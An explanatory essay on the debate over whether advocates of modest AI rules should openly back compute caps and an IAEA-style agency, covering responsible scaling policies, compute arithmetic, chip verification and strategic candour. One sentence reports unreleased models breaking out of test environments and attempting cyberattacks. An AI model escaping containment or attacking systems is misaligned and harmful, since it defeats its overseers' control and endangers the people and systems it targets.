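# Should supporters of modest AI regulation openly endorse compute caps and an IAEA-style agency?

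## The dispute and where it came from

People who want governments to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems disagree about what to ask for in public. Many of them ask for modest measures, meaning rules that leave AI development free to continue, such as transparency duties, audits and security standards. Some of them privately think governments need strong measures, meaning rules that can stop or limit development. The dispute is mostly about two strong measures. A compute cap would legally limit the computation a developer may use to train any one AI system. An international agency would inspect AI development as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material.

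Pragmatists publicly support the modest rules they think can pass, whatever they favour in private. They worry that if they call for a compute cap, policymakers will stop listening to them about audits. The ambitious camp holds that anyone who favours strong measures should say so now, because nobody can reliably predict what governments will accept for an unprecedented technology. The two camps can agree entirely about how dangerous AI is and still give opposite advice to someone about to testify before a legislature.

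### Responsible scaling policies and the quarrel of autumn 2023

The argument took its present form in September and October 2023, in a debate about a new kind of company document called a responsible scaling policy (RSP). In an RSP, an AI developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or building more capable systems until those safeguards improve. It also commits to test its models for warning signs, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to act on the results.

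ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that same month, according to the explainer *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* A little over a year later, *The current state of RSPs* listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having RSPs or similar policies.

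METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests worked, development would halt where danger appeared and continue elsewhere. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and called the policies a first step. It even allowed a developer to keep scaling past its own limits if rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent it. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. People who wanted a moratorium saw this as a plan to continue development.

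The harshest complaint came from Connor Leahy and Gabe, who wrote a joint post in October 2023; Leahy runs the AI company Conjecture. They had talked about pauses with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, and too many of these people, they wrote, reasoned in the same four steps:

1. It would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) stopped, but a stop is infeasible.
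2. I will therefore advocate what is feasible.
3. If I endorse something too extreme, people will take me less seriously on the feasible proposals.
4. So I will be tactical in what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Gabe called this lying. They also said it caused a practical problem, because people kept telling them they were a minority voice and that most of the AI safety community disagreed with a stop.

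One respondent compared the reasoning to that of a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but asks for $15 because $15 can pass. The respondent argued that this is not dishonest unless the campaigner hides the preference for $20 elsewhere. Another asked whether most people on the AI companies' safety teams, or at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, believed in a stop. If they did not, a norm of demanding confessions would lead people to suspect deceit where there was only disagreement. This is a real weakness in the complaint, because its force depends on how many people privately support a stop, and Leahy and Gabe cited conversations but did not give a number.

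The third of the four steps relies on the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose at a given time without being dismissed as unthinkable. The term comes from the American policy analyst Joseph Overton. In the usual account, people who advocate ideas outside the window help widen it. Trevor Levin, in *tlevin's Shortform* (2024), objected that the metaphor hides the risk that pushing for a policy can make it less acceptable, since nobody trying to open a real window closes it by accident. The window can also differ between groups, as a majority of the public may support a position that officials and experts treat as beyond discussion. In October 2023, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz looked at polls on AI and thought this could happen with safety measures.

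### The comment on "AI #35"

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #35* (2023), the instalment of his weekly AI news survey for the last week of October, discusses both the scaling policies and the quarrel over candour. It describes a good scenario in which the policies lay groundwork for stricter rules, and a bad one in which they become "safetywashing", a way to make rapid and dangerous development look respectable.

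He sided mostly with the critics on candour, but he did not accept that hiding a belief is the same as lying, and he thought some strategic discretion was often wise. He called one version of the pragmatist strategy highly reasonable for some people. Still, he thought people more often erred by downplaying their beliefs or keeping quiet, and he objected in particular to the habit of calling any measure that might prevent disaster "extreme".

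A reader's comment under that post made an argument that recurs throughout the rest of this dispute. The commenter reported that people working on AI governance within effective altruism (a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources) had often offered the reassurance that the pragmatists support strong regulation, are not allowed to say so, and will endorse it publicly when the time is right. The commenter now thought this reassurance "likely wrong, or at least oversold", while allowing that it might have come from the wrong people.

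On timing, the commenter argued that pragmatists could surely say they favoured strong rules, since Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most respected scientists in the field, were already saying publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

The commenter asked fairly little of the pragmatists and welcomed caveats. A pragmatist could say "I would support X if we got sufficient evidence that this was feasible", or offer to support a concrete version of a proposal once someone had dealt with a named limitation. Pragmatists could also keep backing easier policies, such as information-security requirements, and say that the ambitious proposals need a great deal of international coordination and would be wrong in some circumstances.

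The commenter objected to confidently dismissing global compute caps and IAEA-like bodies as infeasible. The commenter argued that the world has dealt with too few existentially dangerous technologies for anyone to know how governments respond to one. People in the field readily admit that progress in AI capabilities is hard to predict, and the commenter wanted them to admit the same about the Overton window and the reactions of world leaders.

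Finally, the commenter addressed the goal, quoting Joe Collman, another participant in the debate. Collman wanted everyone with significant influence on policy to know that many people consider a stop the ideal solution, and that the only reasons against it concern whether it can be achieved in the right form. Collman did not expect this to become common knowledge if METR did not say it and the scaling policies and most policy proposals left it out, and thought a stop would then be much less likely.

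The comment's report about pragmatists is second-hand and names none of them. The comment also says, without a source, that experts believe AI has a greater than 20% chance of ending humanity. Its point about small samples is stronger, but if there are too few precedents to show that a compute cap is infeasible, there are also too few to show that endorsing one will help.

Some pragmatists did speak up within days. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), whose author had been refining and promoting the policies, granted that an enforced global pause would reduce risk further but called it politically hard. Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) answered people who had asked him to say publicly whether he favoured a pause. He wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him, but that he was less certain about a partial pause. METR edited its page on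 26 October because readers worried that it presented the policies as a good substitute for regulation, or a conditional pause as a good substitute for an immediate, effective global one. Pressure from allies therefore changed what some pragmatists said, with little visible harm to them, though these statements do not show whether it influenced policymakers.

### Merit, feasibility and the effect of speaking

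The posts of 2023 run together three questions:

- **Merit:** would the measure be good if governments adopted it and enforced it?
- **Feasibility:** what is the probability that governments would adopt it and keep it, if serious actors tried?
- **Effect of speaking:** does a public endorsement by this person, now, raise or lower the chances of the strong measure, and of the modest ones?

Whether a compute cap is desirable and whether it is achievable are separate questions, and neither settles whether to speak openly in favor of one. Leahy and Gabe describe people who reason that because a measure is infeasible, it is better not to mention it. This assumes that mentioning an infeasible measure damages the feasible ones. That may be true, but it is a claim about how audiences react, and low odds of adoption do not establish it. A measure with no chance of passing this year could still make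 an audit requirement look mild by comparison.

The comment on *AI #35* has a similar gap. It shows fairly convincingly that people were too confident about feasibility, and then recommends endorsement. But uncertainty about whether a measure is feasible does not by itself justify endorsing it now either, since a measure with a decent chance of adoption might have a better chance if its supporters waited for a visible accident.

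The questions affect one another. Leahy and Gabe told people who felt stuck inside the Overton window that they were the window. They have a point, because a measure becomes less realistic when the experts whom officials consult all call it unrealistic. People's views of a policy also affect their judgements about tactics. A commenter discussing *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, an essay on the same dispute, observed that people tend to find a speaker's reticence acceptable when they share the speaker's view of the policy, and proposed arguing about the policy instead. That is sensible advice for a forum thread, but it doesn't help someone who has already decided that a cap would be good and has a hearing coming up.

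### What a speaker can say

Between silence and a full endorsement there are several positions. The sample sentences below are invented, and all concern a compute cap.

| Public stance | Sample sentence | What a listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "We support independent audits of the largest models." | Nothing about the cap; many will guess that the speaker opposes it |
| Dismissal as infeasible | "A global compute cap is never going to happen." | The speaker's estimate of the odds, but not whether the speaker would want a cap |
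| Ideal but not yet achievable | "A global compute cap would be the best policy, but governments will not agree to one today." | The speaker's view of the cap's merit and of its present odds |
| Conditional endorsement | "I would support a compute cap if the other leading AI states accepted the same limit." | What would have to change before the speaker backed adoption |
| Full endorsement | "Governments should cap training compute now." | That the speaker wants adoption without further conditions |

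Seen this way, the camps of 2023 disagreed less than their language suggests. Leahy and Gabe wanted institutions to say publicly that a sane world would stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence. An institution could say this and still think a stop unlikely. Karnofsky's statement falls in the same row of the table. The commenter on *AI #35* would have accepted conditional endorsement. The real target of all these critics was dismissal, which means giving a forecast about politics instead of an opinion about the policy.

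People can tell when a condition such as "If the other leading states accept the same limit" has been met. The comment's own example, "If we got sufficient evidence that this was feasible", is weaker because feasibility depends partly on how many credible people have already said yes. If each of them waits for the others, there will never be sufficient evidence.

The risk of making any of these statements publicly depends on who makes it. An elected politician gives opponents something to quote at the next election, but can also introduce the bill. Officials and legislative staff normally speak for an employer, so they may lose their jobs over a personal endorsement, and they exert most of their influence through private advice anyway. Advocates depend on funders and on access to legislators' offices. Unlike a single politician, they can divide the work, with one group asking for audits and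 another for a cap. Scientists with secure positions probably have the least to lose, so the example of Bengio and Hinton is of limited use to a junior staffer.

Company employees risk their jobs and often their shares by speaking openly, and company leaders answer to investors. A reply to Leahy and Gabe described the US Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, at which a senator raised an old remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about superhuman AI threatening humanity's existence, and then turned to jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and spoke of significant harm to the world only after another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. Yet that October, as Mowshowitz noted, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, openly suggested an international body for AI, with the IAEA as one possible model. Listeners also give less weight to speakers who have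 a personal interest in the matter. Karnofsky opened his post by disclosing that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

In 2023 Leahy and Gabe could find very few people who consistently called for a stop in public. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts that by September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower frontier development, after unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. International institutions had changed less. An article from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes a first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 and, eight days later, a proposal from Hassabis for an industry-funded American standards body.

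## What a compute cap and an IAEA-style agency would do

Someone who endorses a compute cap needs to be able to say what the limit is, what counts toward it and who would check compliance. The proposals published since 2023 differ on these points, and some designs for "an IAEA for AI" would not cap anything.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

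For language models there is a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

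A model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second. Ten thousand of them running at half that speed would train this model in a little over three weeks.

The measure is attractive mainly because a developer can do this calculation before training starts. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their report includes a draft treaty.

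The rule of thumb covers only the initial training. Developers also train models further, and some models use only part of their parameters on each token, so a law has to define what counts. The draft treaty includes later training. It also uses the higher of the raw operation count and the equivalent at a standard precision, so developers can't lower their total by using less precise arithmetic.

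### The proposed caps

In *Taking control* (2023), written for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Miotti proposed a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT. Only a new multinational research consortium would be allowed to train anything larger. Companies working above a second, lower threshold would first have to show a regulator that their system was safe.

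Scher and colleagues also set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, but their draft treaty has more rules. It bans further training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models. New training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who see the code and data and allow only techniques on an approved list. Training below 10^22 FLOP is unrestricted. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach that level, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. The treaty's technical body could also permit larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

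*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the "pause button" paper, mentions 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling. It concentrates on how governments could enforce and update a limit.

The table below compares the two levels with estimates for real models. The DeepSeek and gpt-oss figures come from Scher and colleagues, who draw on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute. The GPT figures come from Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The figure for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, comes from Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

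| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Draft treaty (cap at 10^24) | Cap at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 × 10^21 | Free of controls | Below the cap |
| BLOOM | 5.8 × 10^23 | Needs approval | Below the cap |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 times the cap | Below the cap |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 times the cap | Below the cap |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 5 times the cap | Below the cap |
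| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 times the cap | 2 times the cap |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Companies publish little about their newest systems, but training compute at the frontier has doubled roughly every six months, so the leading models of 2026 are very probably far above GPT-4. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would push the permitted scale of training back by several years, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues accept this rollback and point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap warships they already had.

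Much milder rules use the same unit. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess risks and report serious incidents once they reach 10^25 FLOP, but lets them continue. So someone who endorses "a threshold of 10^25" may mean either a modest measure or a strong one.

### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. If that continues, a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP will allow more capable models each year:

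| Years after adoption | What 10^24 FLOP achieves, in FLOP at year-0 efficiency | Cap that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

After two years and a month, the fixed cap is ten times weaker, which is the difference between a cap of 10^24 and one of 10^25. Governments could keep lowering it, but by the fifth year it would be below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could exceed the lowered cap in about three days. The yearly factor of three is also only an average. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

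Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. The panel would track a broad set of capability tests and adjust the limit when a model matched earlier performance with less compute. That is sensible, but the panel would be reacting to progress that had already happened. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. If the cap needed tightening every year, the two rivals would have to agree each time.

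For this reason the draft also bans research that would make AI systems more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that some research would weaken the inspection system itself, such as research on how to spread one training run across many distant sites. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A supporter of the cap could reasonably reject the research ban, but should then expect the cap to stay effective for only a few years unless governments keep lowering it.

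Developers could also get around a cap without new algorithms. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. For gpt-oss-120B, 1% is 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half of what the draft treaty allows. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and could use large models that already exist. A model can often do better if it spends more computation on each answer, which a cap on training doesn't limit. Scher and colleagues say controls on the use of models would have to be more invasive, which is one reason they want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model.

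### From declaration to sanction

Of these proposals, Belfield's gives the most detail on how an agency might grow out of existing institutions. National safety institutes would first test new models, then share their results and methods. Countries would then use international summits to agree on common standards. After that, an International AI Agency would begin to monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections. A separate agreement on chip exports would provide a penalty for noncompliance.

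The agency's work would begin with declarations. Each advanced chip would have a unique identity, and its maker, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Owners of large data centres would declare them, and cloud companies would report very large computing jobs. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would have to account for it. Similarly, states declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors track it through each facility.

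Inspectors would at first work remotely, using documents and usage reports. Later they would visit the largest data centres only, and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring. This would limit what they learn about trade secrets. The IAEA also moved slowly, agreeing its model rules for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

An auditor could check for a breach by sending a cryptographic challenge to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer comes late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The delay also gives a rough check on the chip's location, because no signal travels faster than light. In practice, a breach would probably first show up as a mismatch between the registry, the usage reports and what inspectors found on site.

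The next step is referral, which means taking the case to a body with the power to act. The IAEA's board reports violations to the UN Security Council. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that discovers an illegal training run must report it to the treaty's technical body. An executive council, which at first includes only the United States and China, can approve inspections of suspected sites. Because the council acts by consensus, the two countries would have to keep cooperating even while one suspected the other. The draft also lets both use their own satellites and intelligence services.

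Under Belfield's proposal, countries in the export agreement would enforce the rules by selling advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports to states outside IAEA safeguards. Chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a country that lost access would soon fall behind, but it could regain access by complying. The draft treaty goes further, beginning with diplomacy and economic sanctions and leaving room for other means of disrupting a project.

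Withholding chips would work well against countries that import them. It would do little against the United States, which leads the existing export controls, or against China, which those controls already cut off from the best chips. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than one with China. His agency would therefore have the least leverage over the two countries where most frontier development happens.

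The larger difference between the two proposals is their purpose. Belfield's agency, like the IAEA, would both spread the technology's benefits and guard against its dangers. He says it would not try to prevent frontier development, whereas the draft treaty is meant to prevent it, possibly for decades. Both could be called "an IAEA for AI", so publicly endorsing such an agency doesn't make clear whether the speaker wants to prevent frontier development.

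### What inspectors can check today

Ansari rated twenty hardware-based methods of control on a four-point scale, from usable now to speculative. The ratings are one author's judgement of the published literature, and secret work may be more advanced.

Several useful methods already exist. Cloud companies record which customers use which chips, and for how long, for billing. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy when the customer cooperates, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large computing site, but not what it is computing. Inspectors can visit buildings, and governments can block exports. Chip registries and simple location checks need some engineering but no new science.

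Methods for a country to prove its compliance remotely are much less mature. No chip yet has a tamper-resistant counter that could enforce a FLOP limit. Cryptographic proof that a training run was as small as its developer claimed is still at the early research stage. Secure hardware can verify the work done on a single chip, but training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. The EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them.

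Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least ready. This is right for remote monitoring, but a treaty could also place inspectors on site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think existing and proposed methods would together be enough for known sites. Inspectors would have constant access, watch through tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work. They would switch off any chips they could not verify and, in the worst case, cut the power to the whole site. Most of the methods that work today are therefore intrusive, so governments may refuse them, and the less intrusive methods need years of engineering.

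Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They cite a survey in which Epoch AI located the facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The survey looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies should do better. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, had no known owner.

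Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site a tenth of that size might escape notice. Running 1,000 H100s at half speed, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks and 10^25 FLOP in nearly eight months. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is therefore considerably harder to enforce than a cap of 10^25, and yearly improvements in algorithms make enforcement harder still.

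The supply of new chips is easier to control. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Every year without tracking adds to the stock they would have to find, which is an argument for acting early. Tracking depends on production staying concentrated, but China is spending heavily to end its dependence on foreign suppliers.

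### Three objections to the nuclear comparison

Academics, companies and political leaders proposed an IAEA for AI in 2023, and critics soon objected to the comparison. Belfield answers three of their objections.

One objection is that the main powers agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957, when the IAEA began, but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that leading states already agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security. He grants that scientists have not settled how serious the risk is, and expects tests of new models to supply the evidence. This reply is only partly convincing, because a government that considers AI vital to its security may want to race ahead for exactly that reason. Test results can persuade a government that the risk is serious, but not that its rivals will keep a bargain. Scher and colleagues, who strongly favour a treaty,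 wrote that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

Critics also say that AI is intangible software, whereas uranium is physical and inspectors can measure it. Belfield answers that a finished model is intangible but the process that creates it is not. He estimates that by 2030 a leading training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which nobody could hide. Fewer companies make the key equipment than make the controlled goods in the nuclear trade.

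This is his strongest reply, but it applies to the largest training runs. The run he imagines for 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 200,000 times a cap of 10^24. An agency can spot a handful of giant projects by their size, but to enforce a low cap it has to find much smaller sites. Chips also give off no radiation for border guards to detect, as Ansari points out, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever larger amounts of compute.

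The last objection is that the IAEA failed. Belfield says most assessments judge it a success because it built agreement on safeguards, promoted nuclear energy and caught violations, and he notes that 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it. Whether this answers the critics depends on what they want the agency to achieve. Scher and colleagues credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Belfield wants common standards and fewer dangerous projects, and by that measure the IAEA is a good precedent. Scher and colleagues believe a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so a system with four failures would not be good enough for them, and in their draft they call for tighter control than the nuclear system has.

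### Technical and political feasibility

A measure is technically feasible if it would work once governments decided to carry it out, whether or not they are likely to do so. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but they admit that the political will does not exist.

The technical claim is plausible for known data centres and weaker for hidden ones. Scher and colleagues made it in November 2025 and warn that new training methods could undermine it. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supports parts of it, but covers only specialised AI chips and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Scher and colleagues also expect that leaders would act if they understood the danger, but that is a political forecast that technical evidence can't confirm.

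The two kinds of feasibility affect each other. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more political support for methods that let permitted work continue, because the alternative is to shut sites down. So better monitoring technology could make a cap easier to adopt as well as to enforce. A remote off-switch might make a cap harder to adopt, since many countries would refuse to let a foreign power disable their chips.

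Belfield's proposal and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would both proceed in stages, and the early stages are mostly modest measures: shared safety tests, transparency, reporting of large data centres, and a registry of chips. A pragmatist could support all of these without mentioning a cap. Belfield writes that policymakers need not commit to the agency or the chip agreement any time soon. Scher and colleagues have published the full treaty now so that it is ready for negotiation when leaders become alarmed.

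## The arguments for holding back and for speaking openly

Someone who wants a compute cap can spend years working to establish a chip registry without mentioning the cap. Trevor Levin, whose 2024 post on the Overton window started a long discussion among people in AI policy, suspected that such small steps are often the better route to strong rules.

### Small wins and busy officials

Levin argues that policymakers don't have time to study most of the proposals that reach them, so they rely on quick signals, mainly whether a proposal's backers seem credible and whether other credible people agree. If a group asks for something that sounds unreasonable, officials may also think less of its allies and its milder ideas. In this kind of backlash, modest measures lose support because people associate them with strong ones.

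He paired this with the idea of a ratchet, in which each small reform is hard to reverse and makes the next one easier. He thought the more effective people in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and also leave less to ask for later. His main example was the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave a government office the job of collecting information about the most capable models and the legal authority to do it. A later government could expand that job and authority instead of creating them, and would already have staff who knew the work. Levin doubted that any of this would exist if campaigners had promoted only their ideal policies.

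The example became weaker in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A statute would have been harder to undo, so the ratchet argument is stronger for laws than for executive orders.

A respondent with long experience in Washington said Levin's picture didn't match their experience. Congress now passes fewer bills than in any other modern period, and those it passes tend to be big. Some are transformative laws, such as Obamacare, the Trump tax cuts or the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip-making. Others are "must-pass" packages, such as the periodic renewal of the aviation agency's powers. The respondent thought this favoured bigger requests and couldn't name an influential person who worked by pursuing small wins.

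This correction is fair, but the must-pass packages partly support Levin's view. As the respondent said, members of Congress attach many small proposals to them. A short provision on chip reporting could pass that way, while a compute cap would almost certainly need its own law. The transformative laws on the list also had a president's support, which no compute cap has had.

Another respondent doubted that groups lose credibility because their ideas are radical. Based on informal conversations with policymakers, this respondent thought groups hurt their credibility more by being uninformed, wasting people's time or not knowing which committee has to approve what. Levin agreed that being radical is different from being ignorant, but he thought larger requests have to meet a higher standard. Amending an existing export-control law is familiar and procedurally simple. Creating an agency to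 license training runs is neither, so its supporters have many more chances to look naive. That seems right, though it is as much a reason to prepare well as to keep quiet.

The two also disagreed about the most famous strong request so far. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME for a worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by an airstrike on a rogue data centre. The respondent thought the article had helped, as had Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that leading scientists and company heads signed that year. Levin was surprised. He agreed about Hinton and the statement, but thought they were different because they describe a danger without asking anyone in particular to do something radical. He regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters"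 as an extreme policy, sometimes in a way that seemed to make a milder idea look reasonable, and sometimes to show that those who worry about AI want crazy things or don't understand politics.

Neither of them could measure the net effect. Levin would hear the mockery, but an official who quietly became more open to regulation would have no reason to tell him. The article also combined a halt with the use of force, and people remember the phrase about force. It is therefore weak evidence of what happens when someone calmly endorses a compute cap. Levin's distinction between warnings and requests is a stronger argument against the ambitious camp, because many of the camp's examples of successful candour were warnings.

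Levin said he knew of little systematic evidence on either side. He asked for studies rather than case histories, because each camp can choose the cases that suit it.

### Working as a moderate

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research gave a different reason for restraint, which concerns the speaker's own judgement. He uses "moderates" for people who look for cheap changes AI companies could make to reduce risk, and "radicals" for people who campaign for costly restrictions on development.

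Moderates talk mostly to company staff who know the technology well, notice bluffs and flimsy arguments, and often have something to teach. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they have to win. This rewards confidence and slogans, and it pushes radicals into coalitions with people who agree with them for unrelated reasons. Moderates also make specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them, while a radical may mistake a friendly politician for an ally for years.

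Shlegeris agreed that moderates can become too friendly to AI companies, and he didn't think his argument was a strong reason to believe that moderates have the right strategy. He also admitted that by "moderate" he mostly meant someone who works with company staff. A pragmatist who lobbies a legislature for audits has a less expert audience, but Shlegeris thought that people who seek small changes in government get many of the same benefits, because officials know their own institutions well.

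Yudkowsky replied that social pressure favors moderates whose beliefs sound pleasant. He cited a forecast, respected among moderates a few years earlier, that put the median arrival date of human-level AI around 2050. Other commenters corrected some of his facts, and one observed that a few mistaken moderates don't refute a claim about the advantages of moderate work. A better objection was that moderates face easier questions. It is simpler to be accurate about what a company might adopt next month than about how to change AI governance altogether.

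Another commenter distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies, and a person can have either without the other. The distinction matters here because the benefits Shlegeris describes come from the people one works with, not from staying quiet in public. He shares his sharper opinions with company staff in private. Someone in his position could keep having those conversations and still write publicly that a compute cap would be good, unless the staff then stopped listening. His argument gives some people a good reason to do moderate work but only a weak reason to hide what they think.

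### What influential people know about one another

Joe Collman hopes that everyone with influence will know how many people consider a stop ideal. His hope depends on common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. *Coordination by common knowledge to prevent uncontrollable AI* gives the example of a red traffic light, where drivers stop partly because they know they should and partly because they know that other drivers know the rule and will follow it. The post also cites De Freitas and colleagues, who found that common knowledge helps people cooperate.

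Suppose ten government advisers each privately favour a compute cap but assume the other nine would laugh at it, so none of them proposes it. If an expert privately told each of them that a cap was a good idea, they would still keep quiet, because each would still expect the others to laugh. If the expert said so in public, all ten would know that the others had heard it too. Private candour of the kind Shlegeris practises can therefore improve what individuals believe without changing what they are willing to propose.

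One participant in Collman's discussion accepted that a good enough pause would solve the problem but didn't want experts to announce it. The participant argued that climate scientists would not help their cause by declaring that ending capitalism would stop climate change, even if it were true, and that movements harm themselves when they test members' purity by making them endorse the most extreme policy. Collman answered that people can say "this would solve the problem" without endorsing it as a policy, and can name the policy they consider most practical in the same statement. When the participant doubted that the public would take in so much nuance, Collman narrowed his request to including the sentence in every detailed statement about policy or regulation, and was happy to leave it off bumper stickers.

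The objection mostly doesn't apply to the narrower request, because the people who read detailed policy statements are the people Collman wants to reach. But common knowledge helps only if experts agree on something. A critic of Leahy and Gabe, in *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, pointed out that many experts doubt the value of a pause in scaling alone, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and developers could make a sudden leap once the pause ended. The critic thought that a halt to chip production would work much better but would be extremely hard to achieve. Which pause would work better than well-enforced scaling policies is a difficult technical question, and the critic thought this was a major reason so few experts publicly name one. If all of them spoke frankly, officials might hear many incompatible proposals. Officials would still learn that few experts consider the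 present course ideal, which is useful, but it wouldn't give a legislature a policy to adopt.

### The charge of dishonesty

Leahy and Gabe also claimed that tactical silence harms other people. When respected safety researchers praise scaling policies without saying that they want a stop, listeners conclude that experts have found an acceptable way to continue. Companies then use that impression against anyone who calls for a stop. Junior staff copy their leaders, and funded groups pick up their funders' habits.

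They conceded that honest speakers would lose influence in the short run. They expected the benefit to come later, as many people spoke out together, starting with a joint press release from major safety organisations, followed by similar statements from the companies' safety teams and then from company leaders. This makes their advice riskier than they suggest, because an individual who speaks out loses influence at once but benefits only if enough others follow.

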